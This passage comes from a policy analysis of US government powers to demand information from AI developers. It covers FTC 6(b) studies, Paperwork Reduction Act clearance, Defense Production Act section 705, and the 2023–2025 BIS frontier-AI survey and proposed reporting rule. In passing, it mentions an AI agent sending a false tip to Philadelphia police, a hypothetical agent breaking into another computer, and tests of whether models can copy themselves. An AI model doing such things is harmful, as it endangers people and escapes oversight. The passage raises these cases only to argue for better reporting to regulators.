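These demands appear to fit the exclusion, which begins when an agency opens a case file on a particular party. If the FTC had a real case file on each company, it could send demands to more than ten companies without clearance. But outside antitrust, the exclusion does not cover a general investigation of a whole category, such as an industry. If the FTC wrote one set of questions about AI companies and sent it to ten of them, it would have trouble presenting this as ten separate investigations.

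An investigation can produce more detail than any survey, but the FTC's current investigation concerns possible harm to consumers through unfair or deceptive conduct. Some of what an overseer wants to know is outside that subject. For example, the share of a company's computing power that goes to internal models may have nothing to do with how the company treated its customers.

### How the FTC has questioned AI companies

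Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC question companies for a study without accusing them of anything. Phillips (2020), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Noah Joshua Phillips*, noted that 6(b) orders operate as subpoenas. The exclusion for investigations does not apply to a study because a study has no specific target, so the FTC needs clearance to send identical orders to ten or more companies.

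In January 2024 the FTC sent 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers. The agency wanted to know why the companies had made these deals, what governance and oversight rights came with them, and how the deals affected competition. The companies had 45 days to respond, according to ExecutiveGov.

The FTC voted to release its staff's report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, on 17 January 2025, about a year after the orders. The report covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, which together involved more than $20 billion of investment, according to the FTC. Staff were concerned that the deals could limit other developers' access to computing power and engineers, make it hard for AI developers to switch cloud providers, and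 give the cloud companies sensitive technical information, Tech Monitor reported. Staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Their findings used data collected up to September 2024, about eight months after the orders, which suggests that collection continued well past the 45-day deadline.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to report on chatbots that act as companions, especially to children and teenagers. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. They again had 45 days to report.

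Some of the questions are similar to those an overseer of frontier models would ask. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) asked what data the companies had used for any underlying models they developed themselves, and how they had red-teamed those models. It also asked which safety measures they had considered and rejected, and for the job titles of the people who approved each version for release. Other questions concerned monthly revenue, time spent chatting and the 100 most popular characters. The order covered only companion products, but it shows that an agency can already compel detailed answers about safety testing from several frontier developers at once. In late June 2026, nine months after the orders, MLex (2026) described the FTC's report as still forthcoming.

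The FTC had at least some of the companies' answers well before it published anything, so it learned something sooner than these dates suggest. The dates are a better measure of how long Congress and the public waited.

### Why five and seven

The FTC's public explanations do not attribute these numbers to the Act. The five companies in the 2024 study were the parties to the three partnerships. The 2025 announcement lists seven companies without explaining the number. An earlier study of acquisitions also had five recipients. The FTC's *FAQs* (2020) explained that the agency had chosen the largest technology platforms in the United States by market value, each of which had bought many smaller firms.

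Others think the Act does more to keep these studies small. A legal commentary on LexBlog predicts that 6(b) studies will almost always have nine or fewer subjects because clearance is difficult. A 2020 study of social media and video companies had exactly nine recipients, counting Facebook and its subsidiary WhatsApp separately. Phillips thought the only plausible benefit of this selection was to target well-known companies while avoiding clearance. As a commissioner, Phillips was well placed to judge, but this was a dissenter's inference about colleagues' motives, not an admission by the majority.

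The FTC's long-running survey of tobacco companies is better evidence that the agency pays attention to how many entities must provide data. The FTC decided to address its questions to each manufacturer's ultimate parent so that no affiliate's data would be missing. It explained in a clearance document that this decision raised the number of separately incorporated entities that had to provide data and brought the survey under the Act.

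The 2025 chatbot order, by contrast, told companies not to seek information from separately incorporated subsidiaries or affiliates, though they had to hand over any that they already held. The FTC did not give a reason, but under OMB's rule the instruction helps keep the number of companies counted at seven. It may also help explain why Instagram received its own order alongside its parent, Meta. This suggests that the Act affects how the FTC words its orders, though it does not prove that the FTC wanted to question more companies and held back. An instruction like this could leave gaps when one part of a corporate group runs a chatbot and another part holds the records.

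### What a nine-company study cannot show

A study of nine companies can explain a particular set of deals very well, but it is much worse at showing how common something is. If an agency picked nine companies at random from a large industry and three reported a serious incident, the 95 percent confidence interval for the industry's true rate would run from about 7 percent to 70 percent. In practice, the FTC does not pick companies at random, and Phillips complained that the 2020 orders left out Apple, LinkedIn and Tumblr, among others. A study of the best-known AI developers would similarly reveal little about whether smaller or newer ones skip safety tests.

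Nine companies might account for nearly all frontier training, in which case sampling error would hardly matter. But an agency that questioned all nine would be questioning a substantial majority of an industry, so OMB's presumption would apply. An agency that wants complete coverage of frontier developers therefore cannot assume it can skip clearance because there are so few of them.

The FTC publishes confidential commercial information only in aggregated or anonymous form. With only seven recipients, some of which have very distinctive products, readers could identify a company even from an anonymous figure. The public may therefore learn much less than the FTC does.

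Phillips also expected the answers to the 2020 study to be hard to compare. The orders contained more than 50 sets of questions, and recipients usually negotiate over what they must provide, so one company might give details of its advertising and another details of its algorithms. Phillips thought public comment and OIRA's review would have produced narrower questions and more usable answers. Sending the orders to more companies would not have fixed this problem, and might have made it worse.

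The FTC does go through clearance when it wants to survey a wider group. Its tobacco survey produces a report every year, and the FTC's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request* (2020) describes the recipients as "a combined ten or more" of the largest manufacturers. In January 2025 the agency began the same process for a study of investors that each own more than 1,000 rental homes, by publishing *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Collection; Comment Request* (2025). Rejection is less of a concern for the FTC than for the Commerce Department because FTC commissioners can overrule OIRA, so the main drawback of clearance is the time it takes.

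Clearance may add less delay than it seems to. Phillips praised an earlier FTC study, on how companies marketed violent entertainment to children, for making excellent use of clearance. The FTC published its first notice for that study in August 1999 and its report in September 2000, just over a year later. The AI partnerships study took about a year without clearance. The two studies are too different to show how much time clearance adds, but the comparison suggests that an agency exempt from the Act can still spend many months collecting and interpreting answers.

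## What the Defense Production Act lets the government demand

The FTC's studies of AI companies have concerned competition and consumer protection. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) gives the government a separate power to collect information for national defence. The power is unusually broad, but Congress has only granted it for limited periods, and it is due to expire again on 11 December 2026.

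### How section 705 differs from the Act's other powers

*The Defense Production Act of 1950* (U.S. Congress, 1950) is better known for its powers over production. Under Title I, the President can make a company accept a government contract and put it ahead of other customers' orders, and can allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Under Title III, the government can fund the production it needs through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. The first Trump administration and the Biden administration invoked the Act during the COVID-19 pandemic, for example to prioritise vaccine contracts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

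Section 705, one of the Act's general provisions in Title VII, concerns only information. The government could use it to ask a chip maker how many chips the company could produce in a war, but would need Title I to claim those chips for the armed forces.

The two powers also have different conditions. Before using Title I to control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the President must find that the material is scarce and critical, and that meeting defence needs would otherwise seriously disrupt that market. To demand information under section 705, the President only has to consider it "necessary or appropriate" to enforce or administer the Act, even if there is no shortage, emergency or suspicion of wrongdoing.

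That phrase is also the main limit on what the government can ask about. The Act exists to promote national defence, which it defines to include military and energy production, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. When the Biden administration used section 705 to demand information from AI developers, critics argued that it was stretching the Act too far.

### Whom the government can question and what it can require

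Section 705 applies to "any person". BIS uses the power under part 702 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which it reproduces in *Industrial Base Surveys* (Bureau of Industry and Security). The rule defines "person" to include individuals, companies, state and local governments, and other federal agencies, and a note adds that unions, universities and charities may also count. Recipients do not have to be defence contractors. In a study of AI, BIS could in principle question cloud providers, university laboratories and nonprofit evaluators as well as frontier developers.

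The government can require these people to:

- provide information and reports
- keep records
- allow inspections of their books, premises and property
- testify under oath

BIS could use the Act's record-keeping power to make AI companies log what their agents do, which might reveal incidents such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police sooner. BIS would need to show that the logging requirement served the purposes of the Act. It would probably also need a new regulation, because part 702 deals with surveys and similar requests.

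Section 705 gives recipients some protection. A company that supplies a certified copy of a document can keep the original where it normally does. Anyone subpoenaed can bring a lawyer and make a record of their testimony.

Section 705 also explicitly lets the President collect information for industry studies, which assess whether American industry can support national defence. Without that provision, a company might argue that a study does not count as enforcing or administering the Act. BIS's rule describes broader aims for these studies, including recommending policies to make particular American industries more competitive internationally.

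Before the government requests information, an official with the proper authority must define the inquiry's scope and purpose. The government must also confirm that no federal "or other responsible agency" already has adequate data. This requirement could become harder to meet as other bodies collect more information about AI. If California already held the incident reports that BIS wanted, a developer could argue that BIS should get them from California. BIS might reply that it had no access to those reports, or that reports written for a state safety law lacked the information it needed to answer a question about national defence.

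The government must keep answers confidential if the company asks it to or if the President considers them confidential. BIS treats every survey response as confidential and can disclose one only if the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who runs the bureau, determines that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of national defence. This gives developers fairly strong protection against leaks to competitors, but the government alone decides when the exception applies.

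A person who wilfully refuses to comply can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. An official who wilfully discloses confidential answers faces the same penalties. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer. Answering a questionnaire would cost as much as the maximum fine if it took 80 hours of staff time at $125 an hour. Executives would presumably worry more about prison, but prosecutors would have to prove that the refusal was wilful.

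### One survey from request to report

Suppose BIS wants to know whether American makers of industrial 3D printers could supply the armed forces during a long war. The President has delegated to it the authority to ask, and part 702 cites Executive Order 13603, issued in 2012. BIS staff first define the survey's scope and purpose and check whether the government already has the data. They then write the questionnaire and obtain clearance.

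BIS sends each company an initial distribution letter. The letter explains the survey's objectives, how the results will help the government, and how BIS will protect the answers. It can go to customers as well as suppliers, so an aircraft manufacturer that buys printed parts might receive one too. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that there is no set template for the questionnaire, but that most surveys cover subjects such as these:

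- facilities, products and capital equipment
- suppliers and customers
- employment
- sales and financial statements
- research and development

A similar survey of frontier developers could easily cover computing power and research spending, which resemble topics BIS already asks other industries about. Failed safety tests and misbehaving agents are further from the usual list. BIS could still ask about them, since the list does not limit what a particular survey may contain, but it would have to explain how they relate to industrial capacity for national defence.

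Each company must give a complete and adequate answer by the date in its letter; the rule sets no standard deadline. If BIS asks for specific figures and the company supplies only totals, BIS treats the response as non-compliant. A developer asked how much computing power it used for each training run could not report only its total for the year. A senior company official normally certifies that the answers are complete and correct to the best of their knowledge.

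A company can't refuse to answer because of a private confidentiality agreement. A printer company that had promised to keep its largest customer's name secret would still have to give the name if BIS asked for it. Section 707 of the Act protects the company from paying damages for complying, even if a court later holds the government's order invalid. Both provisions would be useful in a survey of AI because frontier developers have many confidentiality agreements with cloud providers and business customers.

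A company can ask for more time, but the original deadline stands unless BIS agrees to change it. Extensions are generally for two weeks at most, although a company can ask for several in a row. BIS can also excuse a company altogether, for example if:

- it has no physical presence in the United States
- it has no connection with the products or technology in the survey
- it has been in business for less than a year
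- answering would be impractical or take too much time

Two of these exemptions could leave gaps in a survey of frontier AI. A foreign developer might train powerful models without an office in the United States. A new company founded by experienced researchers might train a large model within its first year. BIS does not have to grant an exemption in either case, though it would find it very hard to enforce a demand against a company with no American presence.

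If a company does not answer a survey, BIS can issue a subpoena. If the company ignores the subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order it to respond, and the court can punish continued refusal as contempt. For a large company, contempt is probably a more serious threat than the $10,000 fine. But the Act puts all litigation under the Attorney General, not BIS, so a survey that the Justice Department was unwilling to defend would in practice be close to voluntary.

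BIS analyses the answers and writes its study. The rule does not set a deadline for the study or require BIS to publish it, so the public might hear nothing about a survey that gave the government a great deal of information.

The process suits a study of an industry at one point in time. It is less suitable for monitoring frontier developers, whose models might change several times between the first draft of a questionnaire and the final report. BIS could repeat the survey, but to require companies to report every large training run as it happened, it would need a regulation that created a continuing duty.

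### Why BIS still needs clearance

Section 705 lets BIS demand answers, but the Paperwork Reduction Act (PRA) still applies to the questionnaire. BIS states in its own rule that its check for duplicate data does not replace or change the PRA's requirements. The cover page of a typical BIS survey shows the estimated burden, the control number and the approval's expiration date.

Both laws require BIS to determine the survey's purpose and look for existing data, so one analysis of these two points could probably serve for both.

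If BIS sent out a survey without a valid control number, companies could probably ignore it without penalty. Section 705 does not itself require any particular company to report anything, so a court would probably find that BIS, not the statute, imposes the duty to respond. BIS's rule, however, calls that duty a "statutory obligation", like the duty to file a tax return.

BIS can get some surveys through PRA review faster than most agencies can. It has used a generic clearance for its industrial base surveys, although they are compulsory and OIRA normally reserves generic clearances for voluntary ones. When a survey qualifies, BIS can skip a new round of public notices, which avoids much of the usual PRA delay. OIRA could still decide that a particular survey is too burdensome or controversial to qualify.

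The PRA could matter more if BIS wrote a regulation requiring regular reports. Section 709 exempts DPA regulations from the usual federal rulemaking procedure, but it requires BIS to accept public comments for at least 30 days and answer them in writing. Under the PRA, OIRA has 60 days from the proposal's publication to comment on a reporting duty, so the PRA would set the longer minimum. The difference often wouldn't matter, because BIS would probably need more than an extra month to answer comments on a disputed rule.

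The difference would be greater in an emergency. If "urgent and compelling circumstances" make it impracticable to wait for comments, BIS can issue a temporary DPA regulation and take comments afterwards. The agency would probably still need emergency clearance for any reporting duty in the regulation.

### What happens when the Act expires

Section 717 of the Act sets an end date for Titles I, III and VII, with a few exceptions. Section 705, which gives the government the power to question companies, is in Title VII and is not exempt, so it expires with most of the rest of the Act.

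Congress has renewed DPA provisions at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS), or about once every 17 months on average. The CRS report *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* notes that the 2014 renewal lasted five years and the 2019 renewal lasted six. The 2019 renewal ended on 30 September 2025, and Congress let the powers lapse.

The lapse lasted about six weeks. It ended on 12 November 2025, when the President signed a funding law that also extended the DPA and other expiring laws. The funding law, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026* (2025), renewed the DPA until 30 January 2026, and Congress later moved the date to 30 September. An earlier lapse, in 1990 and 1991, lasted about ten months.

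Another temporary funding law then moved the end date of the DPA powers from 30 September 2026 to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). The Senate passed the bill 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, and the President signed it on 2 September, as Smith (2026) reports in *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*. In late November, Congress had still not agreed on full-year funding or another temporary law, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The DPA extension is a single sentence in a long law, so whether the powers are extended again may depend on unrelated budget disputes.

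Short extensions of section 705 leave little time for a survey that needs ordinary clearance. A new survey takes at least about 98 days to clear lawfully. If BIS had begun on 2 September, the day the President signed the extension, it could have obtained approval on about 9 December, two days before section 705 was due to expire. No company could reasonably have answered in two days. Under a generic clearance, BIS could have sent the same survey within weeks, so an uncertain expiry date gives it another reason to use generic clearance.

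If the Act expires, Section 706 preserves lawsuits and prosecutions over violations that took place beforehand. If it expired on 11 December 2026, for example, the Justice Department could still prosecute a company in January for wilfully ignoring a survey due on 1 December. A company whose answers were due on 18 December could argue that it had broken no law, because BIS no longer had the power to demand them by that date.

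The government could counter that BIS may keep questioning companies for two years after a lapse. Read literally, section 705 supports this, because it gives the President these powers while the Act is in effect and "for a period of two years thereafter". But section 717 lists the parts of Title VII that survive a lapse, and section 705 is not among them. The information must also help to enforce or administer the Act, and after a lapse there would be much less of the Act to administer.

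One way to reconcile the two sections is to read the two years as time to finish existing work, such as checking whether companies had obeyed earlier orders. The government would then have a reasonable case for completing a survey that BIS had already sent out, but a much weaker case for starting a new one. A cautious agency would therefore avoid starting one, and a company that disliked the questions might wait to see whether Congress renewed the Act before answering.

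A lapse could also worry companies that had already supplied information. The confidentiality rule is part of section 705, and the two-year clause refers to the President's power to obtain information, not to the protection of information the government already has. The Trade Secrets Act would still restrict disclosure by federal employees, but a developer deciding how candid to be in the weeks before an expiry date might reasonably want a firmer guarantee of confidentiality.

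### What H.R. 7688 would change

The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688) would extend the expiring powers to 30 September 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it 41 to 0 on 15 April 2026. By 13 August, nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Congress could also renew the Act as part of a larger bill. The six-year extension that ended in 2025 was part of the annual defence bill. In June 2026, the House Rules Committee (2026) received a proposal to attach a DPA overhaul to the House's latest version of that bill.

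H.R. 7688 would raise the maximum fine for refusing to provide information from $10,000 to $100,000. The larger fine might concern a small supplier but would still be a minor expense for a frontier developer. The bill would also raise the fine for wrongly disclosing confidential answers by the same amount. This second increase might do more to encourage candid responses, because it would apply to individual officials, for whom $100,000 is a lot of money.

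The bill would also restrict using the information-gathering power to obtain sensitive personal information, which it defines as information whose loss or disclosure could cause someone substantial harm, embarrassment, inconvenience or unfairness. The restriction would not affect most questions about computing power or security, but it might affect questions about incidents, because records of what an AI agent did can include users' private conversations. A developer might have to remove personal details before handing over its logs, or might cite the restriction as a reason to withhold them.

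Under other parts of the bill, the government could collect information in more circumstances than it could give orders. The President could use Title I's priority powers only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service describes no such condition for collecting information, so BIS could still survey an industry at other times.

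The bill would also create a subcommittee on emerging technology within the Defense Production Act Committee. The subcommittee would study how new technologies, including AI, could affect work essential to national defence. This might give BIS more reasons to survey AI companies and help it explain more clearly why the answers matter to national defence. But the Congressional Research Service's summary mentions no new duty for AI companies to report to the subcommittee, and BIS would still need clearance for any survey the subcommittee prompted.

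## The 2023 to 2025 attempt to require reports from AI developers

The federal government has tried once to make frontier developers report to it regularly. President Biden ordered the reports in October 2023, and BIS used section 705 to send a first questionnaire within three months. BIS then took more than seven months to propose a rule that would have made reporting an ongoing requirement, and President Trump revoked Biden's order before BIS had finalized the rule. This is the best direct test of the bottleneck claim, because the first effort moved much faster than the second even though the agency, the statute and most of the companies were the same.

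| Date | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | |
| 26 January 2024 | BIS issues a mandatory survey | 88 |
| 11 September 2024 | BIS publishes a proposed rule | 229 |
| 11 October 2024 | The comment period closes | 30 |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes the order | 101 |

### What Biden's order required

Section 4.2 of the order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to develop them. These are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They must also be very good, or easily modified to become very good, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. One example is a model that makes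 it much easier for a non-expert to build a biological weapon.

Companies had to report on:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from attack
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they kept them secure
- the results of red-teaming, and what they had done to fix any problems

The order required NIST to write guidance on red-teaming. Until that guidance was written, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run for certain dangers, such as whether a model could copy itself, find and exploit software flaws, or help terrorists get biological weapons. Section 4.2 did not require companies to run these tests, so a developer that had never checked whether its model could copy itself had nothing to report on that subject.

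Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. A cluster is a group of computers networked so they can work on one task, such as training a model.

The Commerce Department was supposed to decide which models and clusters were large enough to require reports. Until it did, the order covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. For clusters, the main test was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would reach the general model threshold in 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. At 40 percent of full speed, it would take about 29 days.

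### The survey of January 2024

BIS issued its survey two days before the 90-day deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning these models. That day the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, said companies would have to "share with us every time they train a new large language model" and to share their safety data, Bullock and colleagues report. Companies did not yet have to follow a common standard for safety tests, according to *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024). BIS may therefore have received results it could not easily compare.

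The survey seems to have gone out under the generic clearance that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already held for its industrial base surveys. When BIS applied in 2025 to renew that clearance, its *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base* listed a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment" among the bureau's recent surveys. Generic clearance is normally for uncontroversial surveys, but Republican officials and some industry groups were already questioning the legality of this survey.

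By September, the department had collected initial responses from major AI developers and computing providers, according to *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Bullock and colleagues wrote in July 2024 that the government had published almost nothing about the reporting requirements beyond the order itself.

### The proposed rule

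The rule that BIS proposed in the Federal Register (2024) would have turned the survey into a continuing duty. It applied to American citizens, permanent residents and organisations, and to anyone located in the United States. They would have to report if they carried out either of these activities, or planned to within six months:

- a training run using more than 10^26 operations
- acquiring, developing or coming to possess a cluster with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations per second and network connections faster than 300 gigabits per second

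The order had set the network speed threshold at 100 gigabits per second and counted only machines in a single data centre. BIS raised the threshold and dropped the single-site condition, so the reporting requirement might have covered a cluster spread over several neighbouring buildings. It planned a separate survey for biological models.

A company would first email BIS a short notice, due on the 15th of January, April, July and October. BIS would reply with detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. The company would have 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an answer if BIS asked, though it could request more time for a clarification. After reporting an activity, a company would have to keep filing for the next seven quarters, even if only to confirm that it had nothing new to report.

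Suppose that in early April a developer planned to start a large training run in August. It would notify BIS by 15 April. If BIS sent its questions on 1 May, the answers would be due by 31 May, two months before the run began. But if the developer decided on 20 April to start a run in May, it would not have to mention the run until 15 July, and its detailed answers would not be due until mid-August at the earliest, when it might already have finished training the model.

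BIS's questions had to cover the subjects in Biden's order and could also cover anything else about the models' safety and reliability, so BIS could have asked about incidents. However, the rule set no separate deadline for reporting incidents, so a company whose AI agent broke into another computer could have waited for BIS's next set of questions before disclosing the break-in.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. That range is strangely wide given that BIS had already surveyed the industry, and BIS did not explain it. BIS noted that all or virtually all models then in use had been trained with less computing power than the training threshold, so many of the first reports would have been about plans.

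The estimated total burden was 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies reported, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or 83 hours a quarter. In its 2025 filing, BIS gives an average of 11 hours per company for its industrial base surveys. The 5,000 hours is still under 2 percent of the 308,000 hours a year that BIS estimates in that filing for all the surveys under the generic clearance.

### What the rule said about the PRA

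BIS intended to collect the reports under its existing generic clearance, control number 0694-0119. It did not think the extra 5,000 hours required changing the clearance's burden estimate. If OIRA had accepted this, BIS would not have needed a new approval. The public had 30 days to comment on the rule, which is the minimum under the Defense Production Act and half the PRA's usual first comment period.

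OIRA might not have accepted the use of the generic clearance for this rule. The clearance was for separate surveys of particular industries, while the proposed rule would have created a permanent reporting duty for anyone who crossed a threshold. BIS never finished the rule, so nobody found out whether the clearance could cover such a duty.

The PRA may also have influenced the rule's reporting schedule. BIS chose quarterly notices and a 30-day deadline, the most frequent reports and the shortest deadline that OMB's rule allows without a special justification. BIS said the quarterly schedule would give it timely information while helping companies plan and limiting their burden. It did not mention OMB's limits, and it might have chosen the same schedule without them. If the limits did affect its choice, they made the government's information less timely, because a company can plan, train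 and release a model between two quarterly notices.

### What commenters wanted changed

SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, asked BIS to limit its questions to the data most important for national security. It argued that this would reduce the burden on companies and give BIS a manageable amount of information to evaluate. The second argument concerns the government's capacity to use the answers, which is the real limit on oversight according to the understaffing explanation.

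SIIA also wanted companies to measure computing power consistently. A developer can count the arithmetic operations its training program performs, or estimate them from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. Small differences in counting can determine whether a company has to report. BIS's rule treated a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. A developer that counted the pair as one would record a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations as 0.75 × 10^26 and conclude that the run was below the threshold.

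IAPS, an AI policy think tank, recommended in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* a voluntary channel through which companies' employees and third parties could also report to BIS. This would have given BIS some way to check what the companies told it.

### Where the time went

BIS finished its survey 88 days after the President's order. It could not have met the 90-day deadline through ordinary clearance, which takes at least about 98 days even if the questionnaire is ready on the first day. Emergency clearance would have been uncertain, because the deadlines that help justify it are those set by a statute or a court, and this one came from the President. BIS writes in its 2025 filing that separate approval for each survey can take "a considerable amount of time", and that the generic clearance lets it finish assessments sooner.

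The PRA would therefore have delayed the survey if BIS had not already had a suitable clearance. Another agency given the same order without such a clearance would probably have missed the deadline.

The next stage took 229 days, from the survey to the proposed rule. The PRA probably explains little of this, since BIS planned to use a clearance it already had. There are several other possible causes:

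- **White House review.** BIS's notice classes the rule as "significant" under Executive Order 12866, which means that OIRA reviews the whole rule before publication. This review is separate from PRA clearance. The notice does not give its length.
- **Consultation.** Biden's order told the Commerce Department to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence about the thresholds.
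- **Red-teaming guidance.** NIST's guidance was due by 26 July 2024, about seven weeks before BIS published the rule. BIS may have wanted to see it first.
- **Staffing.** BIS's 2025 filing bases its cost estimate for the whole survey programme on four employees. This is an accounting assumption, but it suggests that few people were available to write a rule as well as run surveys.
- **Lack of urgency.** BIS already had answers from the leading companies, and hardly any existing model exceeded the threshold.

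The record does not show how much each of these mattered. BIS may also have spent the time using the survey responses to improve the rule, in which case some of the delay was useful.

After the comment period closed, BIS had 101 days before Trump took office. It had to consider the comments and respond to them in writing. The presidential election took place 25 days into this period, and Trump had promised to repeal Biden's order. BIS may have run out of time, or officials may have seen little point in finishing a rule that the next administration opposed.

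The revocation came 360 days after the survey. During that time, the only waiting period that a statute clearly required was the 30-day comment period. The rule's slow progress is therefore weak evidence that the PRA is a bottleneck. The fast survey supports a narrower version of that claim, that the PRA delays agencies that have no clearance ready.

BIS has not disclosed how many companies received the survey, whether any refused to answer, or what the government did with the responses. According to BIS's notice, OIRA's website lists surveys cleared under the generic approval, so researchers may be able to find out when BIS submitted the questionnaire. They cannot read the answers, which section 705 keeps confidential, or the internal drafts that would show when BIS began writing the rule.

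### Whether section 705 reaches AI development

Critics argued that the Defense Production Act is about supplying the armed forces and responding to emergencies, and that Biden was using it to regulate AI safety. Mehra (2025) makes the fullest version of this argument in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. Section 705 lets the President collect information only to enforce or administer the Act, and Mehra reads the Act's purpose as ensuring that critical goods are available for national defence. Presidents have used the Act to get minerals, ventilators and vaccines. AI was not in short supply, and the reports seemed to Mehra better suited to planning future regulation than to securing anything needed for national defence.

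Part of Mehra's case relies on the order's stated concerns about fraud, discrimination and lost jobs, which have no clear link to defence. Those concerns come from other parts of the order. Section 4.2's stated purpose was to ensure the continuous availability of "safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence and critical infrastructure. None of the reports it required were about discrimination or jobs.

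Defenders point to section 705's language on industry studies, which BIS relied on in the proposed rule. BIS said that makers of aircraft, missiles and cybersecurity software already used AI, and that the government needed to know how many companies could build advanced models in case it had to encourage more companies to do so. BIS also said the government needed safety results because an unreliable model could cause deadly accidents in military use, and security information because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model. Inside Government Contracts, a law firm's blog, noted that the survey might also reveal AI capabilities that the government wanted to buy.

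Bullock and colleagues add that safety testing is as much a part of making a sophisticated product as machining its parts. They cite a 2018 BIS study of suppliers for the C-17, a military transport plane. The study included more than ten pages on the companies' physical security and cybersecurity spending. BIS had also studied the American AI industry in 1994.

The defenders have the stronger argument on computing clusters and the security of model weights, because both bear directly on whether American industry could supply AI in a war. The link is weaker for tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. BIS answered that the government might need to invest in industry to counter such dangers. This is plausible, but the same reasoning would let BIS ask about almost any dangerous product.

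Officials also made statements that critics could use against the rule. Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, told Boak that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". In announcing the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called it vital for ensuring that AI met "stringent standards for safety and reliability", although it then connected this with national defence. A developer suing to block the rule could have argued that public safety was the real aim and that BIS had added the defence rationale to fit the statute.

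The continuing duty to report was another weak point. Section 705 allows the President to require reports "by regulation", so its wording does not limit the government to one-off surveys. But Bullock and colleagues, who generally defend Biden's use of the Act, acknowledge that past surveys covered an industry at a single point in time and that an indefinite duty was unusual. They also quote President George H.W. Bush, who objected in 1992 that collecting such data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people in business. Bush's view does not bind courts, but concern about this power long predates the dispute over AI.

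### The major questions doctrine and the end of deference

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of great economic or political significance must show that Congress clearly granted it. The Supreme Court relied on the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to hold that the Environmental Protection Agency could not make power companies shift from coal to other sources of energy. Mehra thinks a court might have applied the doctrine to Biden's order because of the cost of compliance and the intense political debate over AI.

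Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, have no doubt that the doctrine would apply if developers needed the government's approval to release a model, and they argue that such a system would require new legislation. This does not settle whether the doctrine applies to reporting, because under BIS's rule a company could have trained and released a model whatever BIS thought of its answers. Even at $500 an hour, 5,000 hours of paperwork would have cost the whole industry $2.5 million a year. Mehra concedes that no specific cost figures were available, but suggests that compliance might also have delayed products.

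The doctrine would have been a greater threat if a court had considered the principle behind the rule. Defence contractors use trucks, steel and accounting software as well as AI. If BIS could demand permanent reports from AI developers because the armed forces might use their products, it could demand them from most of the economy. The government could have replied that section 705 applies to "any person" and that BIS already surveys a wide range of industries. It would still have had to explain why Congress meant to allow permanent monitoring.

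In June 2024, between the survey and the proposed rule, the Supreme Court also made it harder for agencies to defend their readings of a statute. *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* ended *Chevron* deference, the 40-year-old practice of accepting an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law, and required judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. A court would therefore have decided independently whether "national defense" covers the safety testing of commercial AI models.

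*Loper Bright* probably hurt BIS less than it would have hurt many other agencies. The Court accepted that Congress can still give officials discretion, and section 705 lets the President obtain whatever information is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion". A judge would have to decide the limits of that discretion, but not whether each question was a good one. Courts may still give weight to an agency's interpretation if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time. BIS had given a detailed explanation and had a long record of surveys, though those surveys had collected information at a single point in time rather than imposing a continuing duty to report.

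Even Mehra thinks a narrower order could be lawful if it had a concrete connection to national defence, addressed a specific threat and tied its measures to real defence needs. Mehra expects courts would defer to a president who made AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities in order to guard against foreign adversaries. Some of BIS's questions already asked for similar information, so the disagreement is partly about how the government justified them.

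Nobody sued over the reporting requirements before Trump revoked the order, so no court ruled on whether they were legal. A one-off survey about computing power and security would probably have survived a legal challenge. A permanent duty to report tests of whether AI models could help people make biological weapons would have been harder to defend, although the text of section 705 gives the government a reasonable case. Companies could also have raised constitutional objections.

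### What became of the rule

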